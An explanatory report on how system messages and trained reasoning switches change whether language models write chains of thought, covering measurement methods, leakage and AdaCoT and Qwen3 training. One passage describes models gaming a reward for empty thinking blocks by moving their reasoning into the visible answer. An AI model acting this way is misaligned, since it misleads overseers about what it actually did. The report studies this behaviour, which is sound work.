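# How system messages change whether language models reason step by step, and why the effect differs between questions

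## What are system messages and chain-of-thought reasoning?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A system message is text that a developer places before a conversation to govern how the model behaves. For example, a company that builds a customer-service assistant might use the system message to set the assistant's name and tone and list topics it should avoid. The person who types a question usually doesn't see this text.

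Some system messages also ask the model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, or to answer immediately. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. Models often follow such instructions, but not consistently. The same system message can remove the chain of thought from the reply to one question but not from the reply to another.

### One text, continued token by token

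A chat application displays a conversation as separate messages, but the model receives one long text, which software has split into tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. Every chat model works by continuing a sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on text laid out as a series of messages. Control tokens mark where each message starts and ends and whether it belongs to the system, the user or the assistant (the model itself). A chat template is the fixed pattern for placing these markers.

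In the guide's example, the system message asks for a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template turns these messages into a single string containing, in order, a marker for the system role, the pirate instruction, a marker for the user, the helicopter question, and a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The model continues from there, and its first word is "Matey". Without the last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The markers are a convention. Hugging Face shows two chat models that use different markers even though they are built on the same base model, and warns that either would perform much worse with the wrong ones.

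A system message is the beginning of the text that the model continues, and the model follows it only to the extent that training has taught it to. The message makes some continuations more probable and others less so. It doesn't switch a behavior on or off, as a setting in ordinary software can, so the model may not obey it.

At each step, the model runs the text so far through its layers and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that means stop. A single choice along the way can decide whether a reply contains any reasoning. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, studied models that had only been through pre-training. Such tests usually take the most likely token every time. Wang and Zhou followed some of the next most likely tokens instead.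 Chains of thought frequently appeared in the resulting replies even though the prompts didn't ask for them, which showed that reasoned replies were already among the models' more likely continuations.

### Reasoning written out before the answer

A short arithmetic problem from the university lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) shows the difference a chain of thought can make. Five apples cost $15. Someone buys six apples and two oranges, pays $50 and gets $20 back. How much does one orange cost?

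In February 2025 Hanada put this to ChatGPT and asked for the answer without the reasoning. The reply was $5, which is wrong. Hanada then asked the same question with a request to explain the reasoning, and ChatGPT wrote out the steps:

- One apple costs 15 / 5 = 3 dollars.
- Six apples cost 6 × 3 = 18 dollars.
- The buyer paid 50 − 20 = 30 dollars in all.
- The two oranges therefore cost 30 − 18 = 12 dollars, and one orange costs 6.

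One pair of replies proves little, but it fits what is known about how models produce text. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) formalizes the difference. Let x be the question and F the function that the model computes in a single pass. A model that answers directly returns F(x). A model that uses a chain of thought first computes y₁ = F(x), then y₂ = F(x, y₁), then y₃ = F(x, y₁, y₂), and so on until it produces a stop symbol; the last output before that symbol is the answer. Given 3 + (2 − 1) × 5, the direct model has to reach 8 in a single pass, while the chain-of-thought model can write 3 + 1 × 5, then 3 + 5, then 8.

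Each step the model writes becomes input to the next. Once ChatGPT had written that an apple costs $3, that figure was part of the text it used to compute the price of six apples, so it didn't have to do the whole calculation in a single pass. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) compares this to a person working on a notepad.

Rival explanations are that the extra tokens might help simply by giving the model more computation, or that the steps might help it access relevant knowledge. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested both ideas on two large Google models. In one variant, the model wrote dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed, which provided extra computation with no content. In another, the model gave its answer before its reasoning.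 Both variants scored about the same as no reasoning. For those models, at least, the benefit came from what the steps contained and from their coming before the answer.

A mistake in one step also becomes part of the input for later steps. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, quote a ChatGPT reply that was working out the sine of −3.75π. Partway through, the model added 2π to −11.78 and wrote −9.42 instead of −5.50. It then wrote the rest of the reply with the wrong number in its input.

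### From worked examples to models that choose

In early 2022, language models normally answered word problems straight away, and researchers had to add text to the prompt to make them reason first. Wei and colleagues put eight example questions, each with a step-by-step solution, before the real question. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and scored lower than when they answered directly.

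A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and used one sentence, "Let's think step by step." Adding it raised accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. They put the sentence after the "A:" that introduced the answer, so it served as the start of the model's own reply more than as an instruction. The exact wording mattered a lot. In results that Hanada reproduces from the same experiments, "Let's think" reached 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%, barely more than adding nothing.

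Unlike earlier models, chat models tend to write out their reasoning by default. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 short problems designed to tempt the reader into a quick wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the reader must say when the cave was half full. The answer is day 59, but day 30 is tempting. An older OpenAI model, GPT-3-davinci-003, wrote no chain of thought for any of the problems. Without being asked, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote one in 97% of its responses and ChatGPT-4 in 85%.

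This unprompted reasoning depended on the question from the start. When Yuan and colleagues gave ChatGPT arithmetic expressions after the single word "Calculate:", it tended to write out steps for the long ones and answer the easy ones directly. When they added the system message "You are an accurate calculator.", they report, ChatGPT gave only answers, although the message does not mention reasoning. They did not count how many replies contained steps, so this is a general observation, not a measurement. It is still an early case of a system message switching off reasoning as a side effect.

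Newer models write out reasoning steps by default because of their training. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes that Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had chains of thought in its training data and writes reasoning steps even with a plain prompt. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) makes the same point about modern instruction-tuned models in general.

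In September 2024 OpenAI went further with o1, announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, to teach o1 to use its chain of thought well. On a 2024 competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. People now use the term "reasoning models" for models trained this way. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary.

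The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed more about how it built its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Hanada describes the two rewards used to train its first version, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. The text between such markers is called a thinking block. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, stresses that this is ordinary text, produced token by token like the rest of the reply. The markers let software send that text somewhere other than the user's screen. They also make it much easier to check whether a model has reasoned, since a program can look for the block.

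Developers who wanted both quick answers and long reasoning once needed two models. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced what the company called the first hybrid reasoning model on the market, which could answer almost at once or think at length first, depending on what the user chose. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, earlier Opus models required developers to set a fixed token budget for extended thinking, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 determines for each prompt whether to reason and how much.

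Anthropic's current models work this way too. The company's *Steering thinking* explains that a simple factual question may get a reply with no thinking block, while a multistep maths problem triggers deeper reasoning, and that one conversation can contain both kinds of reply. In gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI whose output format is public, the decision to reason consists of producing the token that opens the reasoning section, as Ronacher describes.

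Developers can still influence that decision. Many models have an effort setting that changes how likely they are to reason and for how long. Some are trained to treat a particular system message as a switch, such as the one in *AdaCoT* (2025) that requires deep thinking before every answer. Developers can also write an instruction in plain English. Anthropic suggests wording that includes "When in doubt, respond directly", and says that such guidance shifts the model's threshold for thinking on every request in the conversation.

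### What an instruction can change

An instruction about reasoning may affect whether the model writes a chain of thought, how long the chain is, and whether the final answer is correct. These can change independently, so an instruction can have effects that accuracy scores don't show. Hagendorff and colleagues added a request for the shortest possible answer, with no explanation, to the end of each of their trick problems. The share of ChatGPT-3.5's responses that contained a chain of thought fell from 97% to zero, but the share of correct answers did not change significantly.

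Chains of thought can also vary in length alone. When Hanada gave the apples-and-oranges sum to DeepSeek-R1, the model reached $6, checked the arithmetic, and then solved the problem again with algebra. An instruction that removed the second and third passes would have made the chain of thought far shorter, but the model would still have reasoned. Anthropic's guidance likewise treats how often a model thinks separately from how deeply it thinks.

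This report is mainly about whether a model reasons step by step at all. It also covers the length of the reasoning, which may help explain why a model does or doesn't reason, and the correctness of the answer, which is often why people care whether it does.

Suppose a model writes a thinking block for both the sum about the oranges and the problem about the bats. A developer then adds a system message asking the model to respond directly when in doubt. The model stops writing a thinking block for the bats problem but still writes one for the oranges sum. In Anthropic's terms, the message has raised the threshold, and only the oranges sum still meets it. This doesn't explain why the message affects one question and not the other, since both need only a little arithmetic and the message mentions neither.

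## How can one tell whether an instruction changed a model's reasoning?

To find out whether a system message stops a model from reasoning about the bats problem, a developer has to give the model the problem many times, both with and without the message. Software normally picks each token partly at random, so the same model may write a chain of thought on one attempt and answer directly on the next.

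Anthropic advises developers to run a sample of their traffic with and without the new guidance and compare how often thinking blocks appear, along with token use, speed and answer quality. These figures describe the sample as a whole. To find out which questions the guidance affected, developers also need to run each question several times and have a reliable way to decide whether a response contains reasoning.

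### Trigger rates and per-question effects

The trigger rate is the share of responses that contain a chain of thought. *AdaCoT*, a ByteDance project that trained models to decide when to reason, defines it over N questions as

T = (1/N) × Σ HasReasoning(rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the response to question i, and HasReasoning is 1 if that response contains reasoning and 0 if it doesn't. In the project's tests, the trigger rate of a model that decides for itself was as low as 3.18% on a sample of ByteDance's everyday traffic. Comparison models trained always to reason or never to reason had rates of 100% and 0%.

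The formula also works for a single question if the N responses are repeated answers to it. Let pᵢ(with) be the trigger rate of question i when the system message is present, and pᵢ(without) its baseline, the rate when the message is absent. The per-question effect is

dᵢ = pᵢ(with) − pᵢ(without)

If the model reasons in nine of ten replies to the bats problem without the message and in two of ten with it, the estimated effect is −70 percentage points. The baseline, which is the rate of reasoning without the message, limits how large the effect can be. If the baseline is 10%, the rate can't fall by more than 10 points, so a small drop may only mean there was little reasoning to remove.

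A baseline that drops only the sentence under test is better than one with no system message at all, because without a system message dᵢ also includes the effect of the rest of the message. Even text that doesn't mention reasoning can change it. ChatGPT, for example, stopped writing out arithmetic steps when its system message called it an accurate calculator. The conversation should also be the same length in both conditions, because Anthropic reports that its models tend to think less per request as a conversation grows.

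A test can't measure these rates if the model always picks the most likely token, because the model then gives the same reply every time and a question's trigger rate is either 0 or 100%. Suppose the model reasons only if it produces a certain token. A message that lowers the probability of that token from 51% to 49% would appear to stop the reasoning entirely, while one that lowers it from 99% to 51% would appear to do nothing.

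### An average that fits none of the questions

Suppose a model reasons every time it answers any of ten questions, and a developer tries two system messages.

| | Questions 1–5 | Questions 6–10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Message A | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Message B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Both messages have an average effect of −40 points. Message B has that effect on every question, while message A has an effect of −80 points on five of the ten questions and zero on the other five. One response per question would hardly be enough to tell the messages apart, because about six of the ten responses would contain reasoning with either message.

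*Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) put each question to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times in each of several wordings, including one that began with "Please" and another that began with "I order". Average accuracy was about the same for these two, but accuracy on many individual questions differed significantly, and the differences cancelled out in the average. Removing the system message also had no noticeable effect on average accuracy, though the report warns that accuracy on individual questions may still have changed. The report measured correct answers rather than reasoning, but differences in trigger rates can cancel out in the same way.

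An overall rate also doesn't show whether the model reasons on the right questions. *AdaCoT* therefore labelled 1,000 everyday prompts by whether they needed reasoning. After one stage of training on mathematics, a model reasoned on every prompt that needed it, but also on about as many that didn't.

### What an empty thinking block means

*AdaCoT* determines HasReasoning by checking whether there is any text between the two markers of the thinking block. This test can produce both false positives and false negatives.

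Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, gave a competition geometry problem to Qwen3-8B, an open hybrid model from Alibaba, with thinking switched off. The thinking block was empty, but the visible answer went through numbered steps, included the remark "Wait — this is not correct", and ended with 51. With thinking on, the model reached 113. Researchers use the term "leakage" for reasoning that appears in the visible answer when the thinking block is empty or switched off. The prompt had also asked the model to reason step by step, which may partly explain the leakage. Either way, the block test would have recorded no reasoning.

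Training can encourage leakage. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined methods that give a larger reward for a correct answer if the thinking block is empty. A model can get the larger reward by closing the block immediately and reasoning in the answer. In an early version of one such model, AutoThink, responses with an empty block averaged 10,845 tokens on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 11,976 for responses with text in the block. The similar lengths suggest that the responses with an empty block contained almost as much reasoning as the others.

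Gan and colleagues use response length to detect reasoning outside the thinking block. For each question, they measure the solutions that the model writes after a full thinking block. If a response with an empty block is more than twice the average length of these solutions, they count it as containing hidden reasoning. They set the limit separately for each question because thinking about an easy problem can take fewer tokens than stating the solution to a hard one.

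On Anthropic's models, an empty thinking block usually means that the model did reason. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that recent Claude models return thinking blocks with an empty text field by default. When the model skips thinking, the reply contains no block at all. A program that looked for text inside the block would report a trigger rate of zero for a model that had reasoned every time.

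Checking for the block itself does not completely solve that problem. When some Claude models use tools such as a file editor, they write short progress updates for the person watching. These updates also arrive in thinking blocks, and by default those blocks are empty, like the ones used for reasoning.

### Reasoning tokens and the position of the answer

Companies that hide a model's reasoning still report its length. OpenAI gives the number of reasoning tokens with each response. Anthropic gives a similar count, based on the full reasoning rather than the summary that developers can request. In Anthropic's example, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens were reasoning. Because these counts measure how much a model reasoned, and not only whether it did, they can be used to detect when an instruction shortens the reasoning without removing it.

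Reasoning token counts don't include reasoning that leaks into the visible answer, since that counts as ordinary output. They are also misleading when a response reaches the developer's token limit. OpenAI warns that this can happen before the model has written any visible text, in which case the count reflects the limit more than how long the reasoning would have been.

Another approach is to look at where the answer begins. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, compared direct answers with chains of thought across 20 datasets and 14 models. To check whether the models had obeyed each prompt, they used a program to record the position of the final answer's first character in each response. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o's answers began at character 28 on average when the prompt asked for an immediate answer, and at character 1,035 when it asked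 for a chain of thought.

This measure detects leakage because steps written before the answer make the answer appear later. It isn't affected by explanations that come after the answer, which can't have helped to produce it. But it only works if the program can find the answer, and the program failed to do so in 12.7% of the direct responses that Claude 3 Haiku gave to GSM8K. A response in an unexpected format may well be one that didn't follow the prompt.

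The average position of the answer can also hide a minority of replies that contain reasoning despite an instruction to answer directly. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, most models' direct answers began at around character 8, but those of Gemini 1.5 Pro began at character 70 on average. When it was asked to reason, its answers began at character 492. The average of 70 could mean that about one direct reply in eight contained reasoning of that length, or that every reply opened with a short introduction. Telling these apart requires checking the individual replies.

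In newer models, the position of the answer in the visible text is a poor guide to whether the model reasoned first. When the reasoning is hidden, the visible text can start with the answer even if the model generated thousands of reasoning tokens before it. According to OpenAI, some of its models can also write visible text before and between stretches of thinking, so text ahead of the answer may be a greeting or a status note rather than reasoning.

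### Telltale words and judge models

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and researchers count these words as a sign of reasoning. Wang and colleagues found none of them when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode, answered the competition problems in MATH500. They describe this model as answering without reasoning, but its responses averaged 703 tokens, far more than an answer alone requires. The model was probably writing out worked solutions without checking them, and such solutions count as a chain of thought in the sense used here.

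Models also differ in how often they use these words. Wang and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to write long chains of thought. On MATH500, Phi-4 used about a tenth as many of the words as Qwen2.5-7B, although its responses were more than three-quarters as long. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-4B in thinking mode wrote about 1,490 tokens per science or maths question but used only 0.22 of these words per answer, so counting them would miss most of its reasoning.

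The counts are more useful for comparing a model with itself, but a message may change the model's style without changing its reasoning. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) measured marker density, the number of these words per token, in hybrid models with thinking switched off. The researchers raised the models' accuracy either by training them further or by shifting their internal activity towards its usual state in thinking mode. For each point of accuracy gained, shifting the activity produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many marker words as further training did. The number of marker words therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much useful reasoning a model has done.

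A second language model that classifies each response, called a judge model, can detect reasoning that contains none of the usual marker words. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to sort responses into three groups: no reasoning, reasoning in the visible answer, and reasoning inside the thinking block. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B used only 24 marker words across all its responses to the AIME problems, but the judge found reasoning in 98% of those responses.

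The judge's verdict depends on the definition it is given. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives its judge a rubric that counts narration of the thought process, such as "let me think" or "let us analyze step by step", as leakage. A reply that only promised to go through the options one by one would therefore count. ChatGPT's solution to the apples-and-oranges problem, which only listed four calculations, probably wouldn't, although the judge used by Wang and colleagues would probably classify it as reasoning in the visible answer.

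Developers can check any of these tests against hand-labelled responses. Suppose a test detects a share s of the responses that contain reasoning and wrongly flags a share f of those that don't. If the true trigger rate is p, the measured rate is f + (s − f)p, so the measured effect of a message is (s − f) times the true effect. With s at 95% and f at 15%, a true drop of 80 points would appear as a drop of 64. Dividing the measured effect by (s − f) corrects for this if the test makes the same errors with and without the message. That assumption fails if the message moves reasoning out of the thinking block or removes the words that the test looks for.

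### Computation without written steps

Even a perfect test would detect only written reasoning. Sprague and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 58.8% of the GSM8K problems when it answered directly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2%. These problems take several steps of arithmetic, but the models wrote almost nothing before answering. They must have either done much of the work internally, while computing the first few tokens, or recalled similar problems from training.

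Recall probably doesn't explain all the correct answers that models give without written steps. On GSM8K-Hard, which replaces the numbers in the original problems with larger and less familiar ones, GPT-4o answered 26.0% correctly without written steps. The written steps clearly helped, since with a chain of thought it answered 60.3% of these problems correctly, and 95.8% of the original ones. But a trigger rate of zero means only that a model wrote no reasoning, and it may still have done a lot of computation internally.

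### How many samples are enough?

Estimates of a per-question effect vary by chance from one set of samples to the next. If the true trigger rates are p₁ with the message and p₀ without it, and each condition has n independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true effect. The noise is greatest when both rates are 50%.

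| Rate without message | Rate with message | SE, 10 samples each | SE, 100 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 22 points | 7 points |
| 90% | 50% | 18 points | 6 points |
| 100% | 20% | 13 points | 4 points |

Ten samples with the message and ten without are enough to detect a fall from 100% to 20%, but not smaller effects. If the true rate is 50% in both cases, the two sets will still differ by 30 points or more about 26% of the time. In a test of 50 such questions, the message would appear to have a strong effect on about 13, even though it had none. With 100 samples in each set, a false difference of that size would almost never occur.

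Comparing a message's effects on two questions is harder still, because both estimates are noisy. For the difference between its effects on the bats problem and the oranges problem, the standard error can reach 32 points with ten samples per condition and 10 points with 100.

The formula is unreliable when all the samples agree. If a model reasons in ten replies out of ten, the formula gives an error of zero for that condition, but even a true rate of 74% would produce the same result about one time in twenty. For 100 replies out of 100, the equivalent true rate is 97%.

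Picking out the questions with the largest differences makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect. *Prompting Science Report 1* shows the ten questions with the largest differences between "Please" and "I order", all significant at the 1% level but without a correction for the number of questions tested. Among 200 questions with no real difference, about two would pass that threshold by chance. The largest differences are also likely to be overestimates, since chance probably helped make them large. Running the selected questions again with fresh samples removes this bias.

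*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of a model's answers to a given question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. The two variances add up to the total variance, and sampling more answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. Testing both conditions on the same questions reduces data noise because differences between the questions' baselines cancel out, but variation in the message's effect from question to question remains.

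For message A, the average effect is −40 points, with a standard error of about 3 points from prediction noise at ten samples per condition. If the ten questions are a random selection from a larger pool, the choice of questions contributes a further standard error of about 13 points. Taking 100 samples per condition would reduce the error from prediction noise to about 1 point but would not change the error from the choice of questions. A more precise estimate of the average effect therefore requires more questions. Finding out which questions respond to the message requires more samples of each question.

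The same arithmetic can show whether a message's effect really differs between questions. Suppose a message is tested on 50 questions, with ten samples per condition and trigger rates near 50%, and its measured effects have a standard deviation of 22 points. Sampling noise alone would produce that much spread, even if the message had the same effect on every question.

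## How are models trained to obey a reasoning switch?

A developer can ask any model in plain English not to reason, but some companies also train their models to treat particular text as a switch. They show the model many examples that pair the text with the behavior they want, then often reward the model for complying. This training largely determines whether the model writes anything in its thinking block, but it has much less influence on whether the model works through the problem in the visible answer.

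### Switches made of text

OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, have one of the simplest switches. The developer writes "Reasoning: low", "Reasoning: medium" or "Reasoning: high" in the system message. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the models to support these three levels, and the average chain of thought gets longer as the level rises. The card doesn't describe the examples or rewards that taught the models what each level means.

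In the gpt-oss format, the system message contains settings such as the reasoning level, and a separate developer message contains the developer's own instructions. OpenAI trained the models to prioritize the system message, then the developer message, then the user message when they conflict. A developer message that asks for an answer without reasoning should therefore carry less weight than a system message that sets the level to high.

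Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models respond to the system message "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off". For DeepSeek's models, Ronacher describes a program called DwarfStar. At the highest effort level, it adds a paragraph to the system message with instructions to use maximum effort and test the logic against edge cases.

Developers choose Anthropic's effort setting in a separate field of their request, but Anthropic says the value ends up in the prompt, so this setting too reaches the model as text. Anthropic can reuse its stored processing of the start of a conversation only while that text stays the same, so changing the effort can force it to process the text again. In one of its examples, a third request repeated the earlier conversation but lowered the effort from medium to low, and Anthropic's servers had to reprocess 3,546 tokens. The setting is guidance for the model, and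 even the highest level doesn't guarantee a thinking block.

*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open reasoning model, describes in more detail how a model can learn effort levels. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, and produced the examples with help from gpt-oss-120b. Each effort level has its own marker at the start of the thinking block. After training, replies were fairly consistent in length at the low and medium levels but varied widely at the high level.

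### Text that a model never learned as a switch

A switch that works on one model may have no effect on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an attempt to turn off reasoning in gpt-oss-20b by setting its effort to "none", which isn't one of OpenAI's three levels. The model still wrote a chain of thought in all 1,000 responses. Llama-Nemotron's switch, the phrase "detailed thinking off", didn't stop the model from reasoning either.

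The trained level "low", by contrast, can remove the reasoning. *BiasTrace* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b questions that test for social bias. At low effort, its chains of thought averaged 24 tokens, with a median of zero, so at least half of the responses contained no reasoning. At medium effort, the average was 86 tokens. The two studies used different questions and models of different sizes, so they don't show how "low" and "none" would compare on the same task.

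A model without a reasoning switch may keep reasoning when given a no-think command, even if it was built from a model that has the switch. Alibaba built Qwen3-4B-Instruct from a hybrid model but released it without a switch. *Path-Lock Expert* added the hybrid models' no-think command to problems from the 2024 AIME. The model still reasoned at length, though its average response shrank from over 9,000 tokens to 7,950 and its accuracy fell by almost seven points.

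### Two modes in one model

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba taught its larger hybrid models to obey that command. Alibaba first trained them only to reason, fine-tuning them on long chains of thought and then applying reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. A third stage, called thinking mode fusion, added the ability to answer without a thinking block.

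This stage used supervised fine-tuning on thinking and non-thinking examples. For the thinking examples, the model answered problems from the first stage, and Alibaba kept the replies that passed its checks. The non-thinking examples covered tasks such as coding, mathematics, translation and role-play. Each non-thinking prompt contained the command "/no_think", and the reply began with an empty thinking block. Thinking prompts contained "/think" or no command, which made thinking the default.

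The commands can go in the system message or the user's message. In longer training conversations, Alibaba inserted several commands at random in the user's messages, and the example replies followed the latest one. A user's command should therefore override an earlier one in the system message, whereas in gpt-oss the system message takes priority.

A program can also write the empty block itself, so that the model starts its reply past the point where it would have begun thinking. Ronacher describes the same technique in DwarfStar, which inserts the marker that closes the thinking block. Unlike a command, this doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but the model can still reason in the text that follows.

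In a fourth stage, Alibaba used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, and part of the reward depended on responding correctly to the commands. Alibaba tested this with ThinkFollow, a set of conversations with commands inserted at random. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after the third stage and 98.9 after the fourth. ThinkFollow puts the commands in the user's messages, so it doesn't measure how well the model obeys one in the system message. The two stages also slightly lowered the model's score on the 2024 AIME in thinking mode, from 83.8 to 81.4.

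Alibaba trained its smaller models to imitate the larger ones. The smaller models first learned from replies the larger models had written in both modes. They then wrote their own replies in each mode, and training moved their token probabilities closer to those of a larger model.

As a useful side effect of this training, Qwen3 can answer from unfinished reasoning when software cuts off its thinking at a set length and inserts an instruction to answer. Alibaba had not trained it to do this.

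### Training a model to choose, and to obey

ByteDance wanted a model that would decide when to reason unless a system message specified whether it should. *AdaCoT* describes each step of the training.

First, a model with 15 billion parameters labeled the questions by applying written criteria to each conversation. It marked a question as needing thought if the answer required several steps, a chain of logic or creative insight, and as not needing thought if recall or one obvious step would do.

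ByteDance then fine-tuned its main model on example replies. Replies to questions that needed thought had a full thinking block, and the rest had an empty one. About 67% of the examples had a full block.

ByteDance tested the fine-tuned model on its 1,000 labelled everyday prompts. It reports accuracy, recall (the share of prompts needing reasoning on which the model reasoned) and precision (the share of prompts the model reasoned on that needed it). These figures imply that about 500 of the prompts needed reasoning. The model reasoned on about 308 of those and on only 13 of the others.

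The next stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics, undid this. Reasoning almost always helps with hard mathematics, so the training kept reinforcing it, and the model began to reason on other prompts too. Recall rose to 1.0, but precision fell to 0.503 because the model also reasoned on about 494 of the 500 prompts that didn't need it.

ByteDance prevented this by changing how the training treated a single token. In this model, the choice to reason comes down to the first token after the marker that opens the thinking block. If that token is the closing marker, the block is empty. Training normally adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is a sum over all the tokens in the reply. ByteDance left out the decision token:

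L = Σ ℓₖ, for all k ≠ d

where ℓₖ is the loss for token k and d is the position of the decision token. The model could still learn to reason better about mathematics, but the mathematics problems no longer directly rewarded the choice to start. With this change, it reasoned on about 335 of the prompts that needed it and 22 of those that didn't, close to its behavior before the mathematics stage.

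A final stage of reinforcement learning covered general tasks, with the reward

R = R_base − α₁P_miss − α₂P_over − γP_fmt

R_base measures the quality of the reply. P_miss is 1 if the model fails to reason when it should, P_over is 1 if it reasons needlessly, and P_fmt is 1 if the format is wrong. Each penalty is otherwise 0. The coefficients α₁, α₂ and γ weight the penalties.

A question's label influences whether the model reasons, but a large enough difference in quality can outweigh it. If a question is labeled as not needing reasoning, reasoning reduces the reward by α₂, so it increases the total reward only if it raises the quality reward by more than α₂. If the question is labeled as needing reasoning, answering directly reduces the reward by α₁, so a direct answer gets a higher total reward only if reasoning would lower the quality reward by more than α₁.

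ByteDance trained four versions with different penalties. The last two columns below give approximate counts on the everyday prompts, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Penalty for missing reasoning (α₁) | Penalty for needless reasoning (α₂) | Trigger rate on 15 benchmarks | Reasoned when needed | Reasoned when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 43.1% | 161 of 500 | 4 of 500 |
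| 0.2 | 0.3 | 53.3% | 402 of 500 | 86 of 500 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 65.4% | 358 of 500 | 49 of 500 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 67.7% | 185 of 500 | 7 of 500 |

The model reasoned more often on the benchmarks as the penalties favored reasoning more. But on the everyday prompts, the version with the strongest incentive to reason did so less than half as often as the second version. *AdaCoT* doesn't explain this result, which may come from chance differences between training runs. On this evidence, though, the penalties don't shift the threshold in the same way for every kind of question.

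### The "always" and "never" messages

ByteDance added the system messages to a small portion of the fine-tuning examples and rewrote the replies to follow them. In reinforcement learning, it added them to some of the prompts and penalized the model for disobeying.

The two messages differ only in their last sentence. Both tell the model that it can think deeply and describe the thinking block, but one then requires deep thought before every answer, while the other requires direct answers. A model that responded only to the mention of deep thinking would treat both messages the same way.

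With the "always" message, all four versions had a trigger rate of 100% on the 15 benchmarks, so the size of the effect depended on how often each version reasoned when left to choose. The first version in the table never did so on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so the message raised its trigger rate there by 100 points. That version already reasoned on every AIME problem, so the message did not change its trigger rate on those.

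Learning to skip reasoning had not made the models noticeably worse at reasoning. Their average scores with the message were between 64.8 and 65.7, compared with 65.0 for a model that ByteDance had trained to reason every time.

*AdaCoT* gives no trigger rate for the "never" message, so it is unclear how often the models obeyed it. The one example in the paper's appendix illustrates how hard obedience is to measure. Two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the starting sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can force a win.

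The model left its thinking block empty but worked through small cases in the visible answer, proposed a pattern and counted the sizes that fit it. It answered 405 instead of 809 because it wrongly ruled out a stack of five and so missed all 404 multiples of five. *AdaCoT*'s test would classify this reply as containing no reasoning because the thinking block is empty.

ByteDance also tried a version that began each thinking block with a short judgment of the question's difficulty. After fine-tuning, this version chose correctly on 85.8% of the everyday prompts, compared with 79.5% without the judgment. It also began to follow requests in the user's message, such as a request for a direct answer, though not reliably.

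The examples suggest that the user's request changed the model's judgment of how difficult a question was. When a user asked what the seventh-century Chinese prince Li Shimin might have written on the night of his coup, the model described the question as complex and reasoned at length. When the user added a request to answer directly, the model described the same question as relatively simple and skipped the reasoning. It first described the question of which mountain is the tallest in the world as simple, then as relatively difficult when asked to consider it carefully. ByteDance didn't use this version in its later training because writing the judgment added tokens to every reply.

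### Reasoning that moves into the answer

This kind of leakage is common in hybrid models. Wang and colleagues used their judge model to check responses from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on MATH500, the 2024 AIME and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In no-think mode, the judge detected reasoning in the visible answer in 92% to 100% of responses, with the lowest figure for Qwen3-8B on MATH500. In thinking mode, it detected the reasoning inside the thinking block in 94% to 100% of responses.

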